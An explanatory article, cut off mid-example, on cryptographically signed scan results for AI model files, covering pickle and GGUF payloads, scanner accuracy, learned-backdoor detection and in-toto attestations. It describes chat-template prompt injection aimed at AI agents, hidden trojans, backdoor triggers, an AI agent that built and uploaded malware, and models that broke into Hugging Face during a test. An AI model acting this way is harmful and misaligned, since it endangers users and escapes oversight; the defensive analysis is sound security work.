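# Signed scan results in AI model files: certifying what a scanner found and where a model came from

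## What is a signed scan result, and why would a model need one?

Users receive a trained AI model as one or more files. A model file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and usually settings and descriptive metadata. Some formats can also include executable code. A model scanner is a program that checks a model file for malicious code, hidden payloads and backdoors before anyone uses the model. The scan result applies to one exact file and records whether the scanner found threats, found none, or did not fully scan the file. A signed scan result is a scan result with a cryptographic signature, stored in the model file or supplied alongside it. It lets anyone who later receives the model check who ran the scan, what the scan found and whether the file has changed since.

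The word "signature" has two meanings in this field. In antivirus writing, it is a known mark of malicious content, such as a characteristic run of bytes, that a scanner searches for. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) uses it in roughly that sense to describe malware whose author had compressed it until no recognizable "file signature" remained. In cryptography, a signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data and that other people can check. Calling the antivirus kind a "detection pattern" is clearer because "signature" can then refer only to the cryptographic kind.

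### The route from publisher to user

A company (the publisher) might train a small language model and upload it to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models and offers them for download. A volunteer then downloads the model, converts it into a compact format that runs on a laptop, and uploads the new file under a different account. A user finds the volunteer's file through a search and runs it, perhaps without ever visiting the publisher's page. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides these parties into producers, distributors and consumers, and the volunteer is both a consumer of the original model and the producer of the converted one.

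Somebody can replace or alter the model file at every stage. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) counts each handoff as a possible point of attack. CoSAI notes that a malicious insider could also tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, which is before the first handoff. After publication, someone who steals the publisher's password can upload a different file in the publisher's name.

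The hub is another weak point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion into part of the company's production infrastructure, though the company found no evidence that public models had been tampered with. OpenAI later said its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking abilities, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

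Conversion is also risky because the converter writes a new file and can put anything in it. The converter may also be an impostor. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could mimic an automated conversion service on Hugging Face and use its reputation to replace other people's models.

A repository's owner can also make a model harmful. The repository keeps its name on the hub when the owner changes its contents, so a file that was harmless when the first users tried it may be harmful a week later. Düzgün found an account that rewrote part of its models days after uploading them.

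### Why a model file can be dangerous

Weights are only numbers, and reading them into memory doesn't run any foreign code. Training can still give a model a hidden bad behaviour, which is what "backdoor" usually means for a model. But much of the danger to the user's computer comes from what else the file contains and how software loads it. Three file formats matter most here.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many models built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, use it. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import and call functions, so loading the file can run any command its author chose.

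Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* takes a pickle that contains one harmless sentence and, as a demonstration, inserts an instruction to print a taunt. When the file is loaded, Python prints the taunt and then loads the sentence as normal, so a victim would see nothing wrong if the inserted command had no visible output. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described the use of pickle as a pervasive security problem. A scanner can't just reject every file with code in it, because code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes.

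Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a short text header describing the blocks of weights, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that the format has no executable content and that loading a file cannot run arbitrary code. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

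A repository can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe, because the loading software also reads the settings files and scripts stored with it. *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) described three flaws that could let a crafted repository run code without the user's permission.

A GGUF file contains everything needed to run a model, with the metadata first and the weights after it. Developers usually build a model in PyTorch or another framework and then convert it to GGUF, as ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, explains. Many GGUF files are quantized, meaning they store the weights at lower precision. Hugging Face's *GGUF* says the memory this saves makes large models practical on local devices.

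GGUF has no equivalent of pickle's instructions, but it carries a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. A hostile template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Software that loads GGUF files also ignores any bytes after the last block of weights, so an attacker can hide a program there. Düzgün found attackers using both methods. The safetensors loader rejects files with such surplus bytes.

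### Digests, keys, certificates and attestations

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If a model file contained only the word "hello", its digest would begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter would produce a digest beginning 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can stand in for the file. A digest alone offers little protection against an attacker, who can replace both the file on a web page and the digest printed next to it.

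A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher's software generates a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. To sign a file, the software combines the private key with the file's digest to produce the signature. To verify the file, a user's software recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. If someone has changed "hello" to "Hello", the check fails, and they cannot make a new signature that passes without the private key.

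Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) applies the same procedure to a real model, an IBM language model that consists of many files. The signing tool lists every file with its digest and signs the list. Verification succeeds at first. After one settings file is deleted, it fails with a mismatch, even though the weights are unchanged.

A user needs to know who owns a public key, but the key itself is only a number. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A certificate authority usually issues it after checking the holder's identity, so a user who trusts a few authorities can tell who owns thousands of other keys. Holders can also sign their own certificates, but then nobody else has vouched for their identity, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

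An attestation is a statement about a file, signed in the same way. For the toy model it might read, "File with digest 2cf24dba…; scanned on 1 March 2026; no threats found." The scanner's operator signs the whole statement, so the signature will no longer verify if the file's owner changes "threats found" to "no threats found" in a statement. If the owner attaches the statement to a different file, that file's digest won't match the one in the statement.

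Signing a statement doesn't make it true. In CoSAI's description, the user first decides whether to trust the party making the claim, then verifies the signature, and only then believes the attestation's contents. A claimant who is found to have signed something false loses trust for the future, and the signature helps here too by linking the false claim to the key that signed it.

### Three claims about the same file

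People who call a model "verified" may mean that its bytes are unchanged, that a certain publisher released them, or that a scanner found nothing in them. A publisher's signature ties a digest to an identity, so it supports the first two claims but contains no information about a scan. In CoSAI's scheme, a scan result, like a benchmark score, would be a "generic property claim" of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A".

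Any one of the claims can hold while the other two fail. In 2026, attackers created a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. They copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that fetched data-stealing malware, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). A user who compared the digests of the downloaded files with those of the hub's copy would have found that they matched, because the files were the ones the attackers had uploaded. But OpenAI had not released them, and HiddenLayer's researchers found the malicious script.

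The company with the small language model releases a file on Monday. On Friday it releases another under the same name, unaware that an employee has added a payload to it. The company did release Friday's file and may well have signed it, but the bytes differ from Monday's, and a competent scanner finds the payload.

In the SolarWinds attack on ordinary software, libraries with a backdoor carried a valid digital certificate. According to Pearcy, the certificate helped them escape detection for months. The case is good evidence that a genuine signature can make people less careful about contents nobody has examined.

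Suppose the volunteer who converted the model is honest and a scanner finds nothing in the converted file. Conversion still produced a new file that the publisher never released. The file may be harmless, but a user who wants the publisher's model has only the volunteer's word that these are its weights. The GGUF format has fields for the author and original source, but whoever writes the file can put anything in them.

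Users of the Hugging Face Hub can sign each change they make to a repository. Hugging Face says that such a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.

### Signing the scanner's claim

Without a signed result, a user who wants to know whether a model is clean can either scan it or trust the hub. Scanning requires a program that can parse the file's format and has up-to-date detection patterns, and it takes time when the weights are tens of gigabytes. Every user who scans the same file repeats this work.

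Relying on the hub's scan results is more convenient. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file whenever the owner changes the repository, then shows the outcome in a badge. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page shows that the hub also displays results from outside companies, including JFrog. Microsoft offers a similar assurance for its Azure AI catalog. Hiep Dang of HiddenLayer describes how that company's scanner checks open models before they enter the curated collection.

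These results are useful, but a badge is part of a web page, so it doesn't stay with the file when a user downloads it, copies it to a company's internal store or passes it to a colleague. The user also has to trust the hub to report the scanner's result faithfully and to serve the same bytes that the scanner checked.

A signed scan result keeps the scanner's claim with the model instead of on the hub. The scanner computes the file's digest and inspects the file. It records the outcome and the digest, signs both with its operator's private key, and stores this attestation in the file or next to it. The user's software later recomputes the digest, compares it with the one in the attestation, verifies the signature against the operator's certificate, and reads the outcome. The software still has to read the entire file once, but computing a digest is the same simple operation for every format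 and requires no knowledge of malware.

Pearcy argues for combining scanning and signing because a scan describes a model only at the moment of analysis, and a signature can show that the model in use is the one the scanner analysed. HiddenLayer has an interest in both techniques, since it sells a scanner and lists five patents on model integrity, covering cryptographic provenance tracking and the detection of hidden backdoors.

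Under this arrangement, the user has to trust the scanner's operator rather than the hub to report results truthfully. A dishonest or compromised hub could delete a signed result, but it could not forge one without the operator's key. The user relies on the operator to keep that key safe and to run an effective scanner, since a scanner can miss problems in a file. The operator need not be the publisher. CoSAI allows hubs and other parties to add their own claims as separate attestations, so one model file could carry results from several scanners, and those results could disagree.

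## What does a model scanner look for, and how far can its result be trusted?

Most model scanners are static, meaning they read a file's bytes without loading the model. Dynamic scanners load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what happens on the computer. Scanners that search the weights for backdoors also run the model, but they examine its outputs. Each method catches different threats and makes different mistakes, so a signed "no threats found" is more reliable from some scanners than from others, and it is almost no evidence that a file is free of certain threats.

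### Reading a file without loading it

Protect AI's *ModelScan* is a free, open-source static scanner. It covers pickle files and two formats common among TensorFlow users, H5 and SavedModel. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has since bought Protect AI and sells its own commercial scanner.

A static scanner first identifies the file's format. The file's name is a poor guide to this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,266 files that had extensions suggesting pickle but no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and found that 580 of them did not need pickle. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes a scanner that inspects the file itself, then selects deeper checks that suit its format.

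The scanner then parses the file, breaking it into parts according to the format's rules. For a pickle file, it reads the instructions in order and records what each would do, without running them. Most instructions only rebuild lists, numbers and other ordinary objects. Qin and colleagues identify three kinds that matter for security: those that import a function or object from a Python library, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. The clearest sign of an attack is an instruction that imports `os.system`, which runs operating system commands, followed by one that calls it.

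Scanners decide less obvious cases by checking a file's imports against lists of functions. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of risky functions and flags any file that imports one. Fickling, the Trail of Bits scanner, uses an allowlist and flags every import that is not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on its hub, combines the two. A denylist misses any dangerous function its maintainers have not thought of, while an allowlist flags harmless models that use an unusual one. Some functions fit neither list. For example, attackers can use Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but many models in the popular YOLO image-recognition family also need it to load.

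The scanner also reads the metadata. In a GGUF file this includes the chat template, where the scanner can look for hidden instructions and for operators that might reach outside the template language. Düzgün points out that models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, usually in a separate settings file. A scan of the weights file alone would miss a template stored separately.

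A payload can also sit among the tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold the weights) or after the last one. A disguised payload among the tensors is hard to find because almost any sequence of bytes could be a legitimate set of weights. Surplus bytes at the end are much easier to find. The header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of every tensor, so the scanner can calculate where the data should end and compare that with the file's length. If the header accounts for 5,000 megabytes and the file is 5,011 megabytes long, 11 megabytes are unexplained. They may be harmless, since a signature could also go there, but the scanner can detect the extra bytes even when it cannot identify them.

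Finally, the scanner gives each finding a severity. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* defines eleven categories by the technique an attacker would use:

| Severity | What the scanner found |
|---|---|
| Critical | Code that runs when the model loads |
| High | Reading of private data on loading; network requests on loading; exploitable compression; suspicious functions; a backdoor in the computational graph |
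| Medium | Denial of service; access to files outside the model's folder; a tampered file format; code or files loaded from an unexpected location |
| Low | Payloads embedded in the tensors |

A model's computational graph is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output. Some formats store the graph in the file, and an attacker can add a branch to it that acts only on certain inputs. A scanner can sometimes detect such a branch, but a backdoor learned in training leaves the graph unchanged.

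Palo Alto Networks instead groups threats by when they take effect. Deserialization threats act when software loads the model, runtime threats act when someone uses it, and backdoor threats give it a hidden alternative behaviour. The company's scanner also applies rules that have little to do with malice. A sample result for a GGUF file shows an overall "FAIL" and lists two violations, a template that would run code and a file format that the customer had not approved. A harmless GGUF file would fail under the same rules but could pass for a customer who had approved the format. Someone who sees only "FAIL" therefore cannot tell whether the scanner found a threat or the file only broke a customer's rule.

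### Running the model in isolation

Some model files and repositories include ordinary program code, and no method can always predict what a program will do just by reading it. Ravia (2025), in *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed*, argues for dynamic scanning for this reason. The scanner loads the model in a sandbox, gives it an input, and logs every operation. Loading a model should involve little more than reading a file from disk, so an attempt to open a network connection or start a command stands out, however the code is written. Ravia works for the company that developed one such scanner, and the article gives examples but no error rates.

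A dynamic scan records only what happened under the conditions of that run. It also exposes the scanning computer to the suspect code, so the sandbox must contain that code. Qin and colleagues excluded one tracing tool from their comparison because it loads the file before analysing it, which they considered unsafe on a local machine.

Their own scanner, DITTO, uses the normal loading software to find the pickle instructions but intercepts them before Python can execute them. It then simulates the instructions, replacing each sensitive operation with a placeholder that records the operation's origin and what it would have acted on. In one malicious model, the simulation produced 258 steps, of which DITTO kept two: the import of Python's `eval`, a function that executes text as code, and its use on a string the attacker had supplied. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether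 they belong to ordinary loading.

### What scans of Hugging Face have found

Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face's public models in October 2024. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. That is roughly one affected model for every 27 repositories. Düzgün, working for the security research group Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models.

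Most of the gap comes from what each scan counted. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its author intended, reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Düzgün's five are GGUF models with demonstrably hostile content. Neither number measures how many dangerous models the hub holds, because the 51,700 include an unknown share of harmless ones and the five leave out attacks that use other formats and scripts.

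The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so fewer people may have been affected. The count had reached 2,807 when the company removed all five on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

Two accounts were responsible. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* dates the first account's two uploads to 14 and 16 November. That account, Mir2k, had placed a Windows remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, after the last tensor in each file. At first nothing would have started the trojan. On 26 November Mir2k rewrote both chat templates so that the model began every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack the trojan from the model file onto their own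 disk. The other account, timdedid, aimed its three models at AI agents that can run commands. When a certain phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

A scan of Mir2k's template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong, but a check of the file's length would already have revealed the extra bytes. A scanner might still have let the file through if it rated those bytes as low severity, as HiddenLayer does for payloads inside tensors. Changing the template changed the file's digest, so a clean result signed on 20 November would not have matched the version used to attack people.

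Düzgün's count doesn't include the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, which attacked through a script. The Hacker News reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated this number to make the repository look trustworthy. The script fetched its commands from a public web page, so the attackers could switch to a different payload without editing the repository. Any signed scan result would still have been valid because the file digests would not have changed.

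On 24 November 2026, the software security company JFrog reported a campaign in which an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings. The agent, ARTEX, is a hacking tool that in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it. The agent published what looked like a small Llama model but was a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's API key and database password to a Hugging Face repository.

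Five hours later the same account published a second model under a new account name. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had no pickle file to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The absence of a warning was correct for each file the scanner could read, but a user could easily have taken it as a judgment on the whole repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

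### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements for pickle files. They collected 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, checked the labels, and ran four scanners on them. Each scanner's false-alarm and miss rates in the table cover only the files it managed to process.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
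|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default allowlist permits only a few built-in Python objects, and real models also use functions from machine-learning libraries. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms, but it passed seven malicious files and, judging by its rates, could not process about nine more. It gave no malware warning for about 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%. Whether the nine unprocessed files endanger users depends on whether they treat a failed scan as a warning or a pass.

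PickleScan's false-alarm rate on an ordinary sample of models is probably lower than 28.7%, because the harmless files in this test were not typical. The researchers took 685 of them from files with no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and another 21 because Hugging Face had labelled them "unsafe". PickleScan was bound to flag those 21, since the labels came from its own scans.

Among popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files with valid results. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were customized YOLO models that use `getattr` to load. Someone who works with these models will soon learn to ignore the warning, and may then ignore a correct warning too.

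DITTO made the fewest errors, but its creators also built the test, and its results depend on the language model inside it. When they replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. The default model's results also varied between runs, and in 7 of 20 false alarms its verdict contradicted its reasoning. The same version of such a scanner could produce different results for the same file, and both results could carry valid signatures.

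Misses also happen outside benchmarks. *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, February 2025) reported that ReversingLabs researchers had found two models that could give an attacker remote control of a user's computer. Screenshots suggest the models had been on the hub for more than eight months. PickleScan had stopped with an error on their pickle data and had not reported the dangerous functions in it. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. A scan that ends in such an error should be recorded as "not fully scanned", so a system needs that result in addition to "threats found" and "none found".

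### Why learned backdoors are harder to find

Malicious code in a model file must be in a language that the loading software will execute, so a scanner can parse the code and list its operations. This method can't detect a backdoor learned in training, which is spread across millions or billions of weights, none of them harmful alone. The backdoored file can have the same format and size as a clean one, and the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

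A scanner cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Even with 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Further training can't be relied on to remove such backdoors either. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to do so in earlier work by Anthropic.

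*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which narrows the search by exploiting memorization. A backdoored model tends to memorize the examples that taught it the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has the model continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The outputs often reproduce the poisoned examples. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur.

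Next, it breaks these strings into candidate triggers and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives every candidate *x* a score, averaged over the prompts *p*:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p) ]

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. L_attn measures attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences each step. It is low when the rest of the prompt places little attention on the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it. L_ent measures entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

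The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (87.8%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner missed backdoors when it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or to rank it in the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would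 do the same about one time in twenty.

These are good results for backdoors like those the team tested, which mostly had a fixed trigger phrase. The scanner can search for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final comparison needs some measure of bad behaviour. The researchers wrote one measure for the fixed sentence and another for insecure code. Someone checking an unfamiliar model would have to guess what to measure. Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be one defence among several.

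Backdoors triggered by a topic look much harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs without giving the model a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. This is evidence against the assumption that triggers leak readily, but it doesn't measure the scanner's miss rate, because the researchers used a single sampling setting and did not run Microsoft's full procedure. Separately, in a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor made the model do, information a scanner usually lacks.

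### What a clean result does to the odds

*Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose that 1 in 10,000 model files is malicious, and that a scanner misses 20% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million files would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Reported clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Before the scan, a given file had a 10 in 100,000 chance of being malicious. Among the files reported clean, 20 in 989,921 are malicious, or about 2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the original risk. Of the 10,079 flagged files, only 80 are malicious, about 0.8%, so more than 99% of the flags are false alarms.

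In general, if *p* is the share of malicious files, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the risk that remains after a clean result is

mp / [ mp + (1 − f)(1 − p) ]

When malicious files are rare and false alarms are few, the chance that a file with a clean result is malicious is close to *m* times *p*. Of the scanner's two error rates, the miss rate therefore has nearly all the effect on how far a clean result can be trusted. The false-alarm rate mostly affects how far a flag can be trusted. At ModelScan's measured rate of 4.9%, the share of flagged files that are malicious would fall from 0.8% to about 0.16%.

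If 1 in 10,000 models has a learned backdoor and the scanner misses 95% of them, 95 of the 100 backdoored models in a million would receive a clean result. A clean result would then lower the risk that a model has a backdoor only slightly, from 10 in 100,000 to 9.6. At the 12% miss rate that Microsoft's scanner had for fixed-output backdoors, the risk would fall to about 1.2 in 100,000, but only for that kind of backdoor. A signed statement of "no threats found" could thus be strong evidence that a file contains no malicious code but almost no evidence that its weights are free of backdoors.

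Scanners share some failures, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two scanners that each miss 20% of malicious files would together miss only 4%. In Qin and colleagues' test, however, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to process the same seven malicious files, and all three flagged the same 21 harmless ones. Attackers can increase this overlap by running the free scanners on a file before uploading it and publishing only what passes. Scanners are therefore likely to miss a larger share of new attacks than of the known attacks used to test them.

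## What exactly does the scanner sign?

The scanner's operator signs a short statement about the model file. The statement is usually a few kilobytes at most and contains a description of the scan and the file's digest, which ties the statement to one exact file. The signature protects the statement from alteration even if it is vague or incomplete, so how much a user can learn from a verified statement depends on which fields the operator includes.

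### Patents on scanning and signed assessments

HiddenLayer holds two US patents called "Scanning and detecting threats in machine learning models". Number 11,954,199 was issued on 9 April 2024 (Trea, *HiddenLayer, Inc*), and number 12,314,380 on 27 May 2025 (Patent Leaderboard, *Eoin Wickens*). In their background statement for the earlier patent, the inventors wrote that people usually discover a threat to a model only after it has damaged the model or the system that runs it (quoted in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News, *Patent Issued for Scanning and detecting threats in machine learning models*, 2024).

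*Securing AI Through Patented Innovation* (Pearcy, 2025) counts five model-integrity patents in HiddenLayer's portfolio, and these are probably two of them. Trea also lists one patent on model provenance and two on model fingerprinting, which would bring the total to five.

An Intel patent application, *Artificial intelligence model accuracy validation* (US 18/665,188), describes a signed record of a model's accuracy. A computer measures the accuracy with software applied by a trusted third party and a set of input data. It then produces a signed artifact based on the accuracy statistics, the software and the data, and sends it to the model's user. To interpret "no threats found", a user needs to know which scanner ran and which threats it could recognize, just as they need to know the test questions to interpret an accuracy score. A scan statement also needs a digest of the model, which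 the abstract does not list among the things the artifact is based on.

US patent 12,192,372, which Patent Leaderboard dates to 7 January 2025, is titled "Systems and methods for provable provenance for artificial intelligence model assessments". "Provenance" here refers to the origin of the assessment rather than the model. A scan result also has an origin, because somebody ran a particular program with particular settings on a particular day.

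With an ordinary signature, the user still has to trust the operator that the scan ran as described. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes hardware evidence for a company that wants to prove a model's benchmark results without revealing the weights. The model, test code and test data go into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software cannot read or alter. The environment runs the benchmark and produces a cryptographic attestation of the results, which are then published in a public registry. A scanner could run the same way, which would help most with commercial scanners, because users can't inspect their detection rules or repeat their scans. The attestation would show that the stated scanner had run, but the scanner could still miss a threat.

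### From file to signed statement

The general procedure has six steps:

1. **Fix the bytes.** The operator makes a private copy of the model file that nobody else can change.
2. **Compute the digest** of that copy.
3. **Scan the same copy** and record the outcome, including any part the scanner could not read.
4. **Build the statement**, which combines the digest with the details of the scan.
5. **Sign the statement** with the operator's private key.
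6. **Attach it** to the model, either inside the file or beside it. Writing a signature into a file changes the file, so an operator who embeds it must first settle which bytes the digest covers.

The first step is easy to neglect because people usually refer to a model by name. Suppose an operator scans "toy-model" at noon, the owner uploads a new version at 12:01, and the signing program then fetches "toy-model" to compute its digest. The program will produce a valid signature that ties the noon scan result to the new version, which nobody has scanned.

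Developers already follow a similar procedure for container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. One command runs Trivy, a free scanner, which scans the image and writes a record of the result. A second command runs Cosign, a free signing tool, which wraps the record in an attestation, signs it with the operator's key and uploads it to the registry that stores the image. The operator needs permission to write to that registry unless they tell Cosign not to upload anything.

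Both commands take the image's name as an argument, so the one-minute gap can occur here too. An operator can close it by giving both commands the image's digest instead of a name that may later point to a different image.

### The fields of a useful statement

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| File digest | Anyone can attach the statement to a different file. |
| Scanner's name and version | Users can't tell whether the scanner had a fault that its developers later fixed. |
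| Version of the detection rules | Users can't tell whether the scanner could have recognized a recent attack. |
| Start and finish times | An old result looks as good as a new one. |
| Scope | A scan of the weights file can pass for a scan of the whole repository. |
| Result | Software has to guess the outcome from the list of findings. |
| Findings | Users can't tell a password stealer from a file format that a customer has banned. |

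The scanner and its rules need separate version numbers because many scanners update their rules more often than their code. A new release of a scanner could also run with old rules. For example, the template in the Cosign specification for vulnerability scans has a field for the options used in the scan, and one of the sample values is `--skip-db-update`, which makes Trivy use the copy of its vulnerability database it already has.

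Cosign's format for scan records makes the scanner's identity, the scanner's version and the database version optional. It requires the start and finish times, so a valid record could show when a scan ran without identifying the scanner. A later version of the format, in the code for the supply-chain tool GUAC on pkg.go.dev, adds the time of the database's last update. A comment in the code labels this field as required, but the code omits it if it has no value.

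For a scanner such as DITTO, the version also has to specify which language model the scanner uses, because DITTO's miss rate depends on that model.

A signature doesn't ensure that the fields agree with one another. In the worked example in Cosign's specification, the scan finishes on 6 August 2021, but the image it describes has a creation date of 12 November 2021. The example is only documentation, probably combined from the output of two separate runs, but a real record with the same mistake would still pass a signature check.

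The certificate identifies the signer, while the scanner's name is part of the signed claim, and the two can belong to different parties. houba's *Scan attestation predicate (/scan/v1)* defines a signed summary of a report that some other scanner produced, and states that houba did not run that scanner. The signature is therefore evidence only that houba received and summarized such a report. The format requires a digest of the full report, so a user who obtains the report can check that it is the one summarized. Using a digest in place of the report also keeps the statement small when the report is long.

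A scanner can record its findings in the format used by Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, a public scan record from November 2024. Each entry has a rule code, a description and a verdict. Two of the entries concern Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library that lets a model contain arbitrary code. Rule PAIT-KERAS-100 gives the verdict "suspicious" for a layer that *can* execute code when the model loads, and PAIT-KERAS-101 gives "unsafe" for arbitrary code execution that the scanner has detected. Without the codes and descriptions, a user would struggle to tell a risky feature from an apparent attack.

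### The in-toto statement

Scanner developers can structure these fields using in-toto's common format for verifiable claims about software. in-toto is an open project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and scan results were among the format's intended uses from early on. A draft of the format includes a hypothetical attestation from Google's image scanner that it found no vulnerabilities in a certain container image at a particular time.

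An in-toto statement has four parts:

- `_type` identifies the text as an in-toto statement and gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the files that the claim is about, each with a name and a digest.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim.
- `predicate` contains the claim itself.

The name in the subject is only a label. Software should match a statement to a file by the file's digest, so a scan result still applies after a user renames the model file, and an attacker can't reuse a clean file's result by giving a malicious file the same name.

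The subject can list several files, which suits a model split into parts. But if a single overall result covers ten files, "threats found" could refer to any of them, so the findings have to identify the affected file.

Software uses the predicate type to interpret the fields that follow. The word "passed" might refer to a malware scan in one format and an accuracy test in another, so a program that checks for the word but not the type could accept the wrong kind of claim. Developers can choose an existing type or create one, and according to the early in-toto specification, nobody registers them. A scanner company can therefore easily publish its own format, but every user's software then needs extra code to read it. The in-toto maintainers also vet a set of predicates for common uses and accept proposals for new ones.

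The format guarantees very little about content. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* shows a minimal statement about a file called "example", with a digest of 64 zeros and an empty predicate. It would pass a syntax check, and an operator's signature on it would be valid, even though it makes no claim about any real file.

### The signing envelope

The statement has no room for a signature, so the signer puts both into an outer layer, the envelope. in-toto uses a format called DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. (Red Hat's page uses the word "envelope" for the statement itself.) A DSSE envelope contains the statement, a label for its type and one or more signatures:

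```json
{
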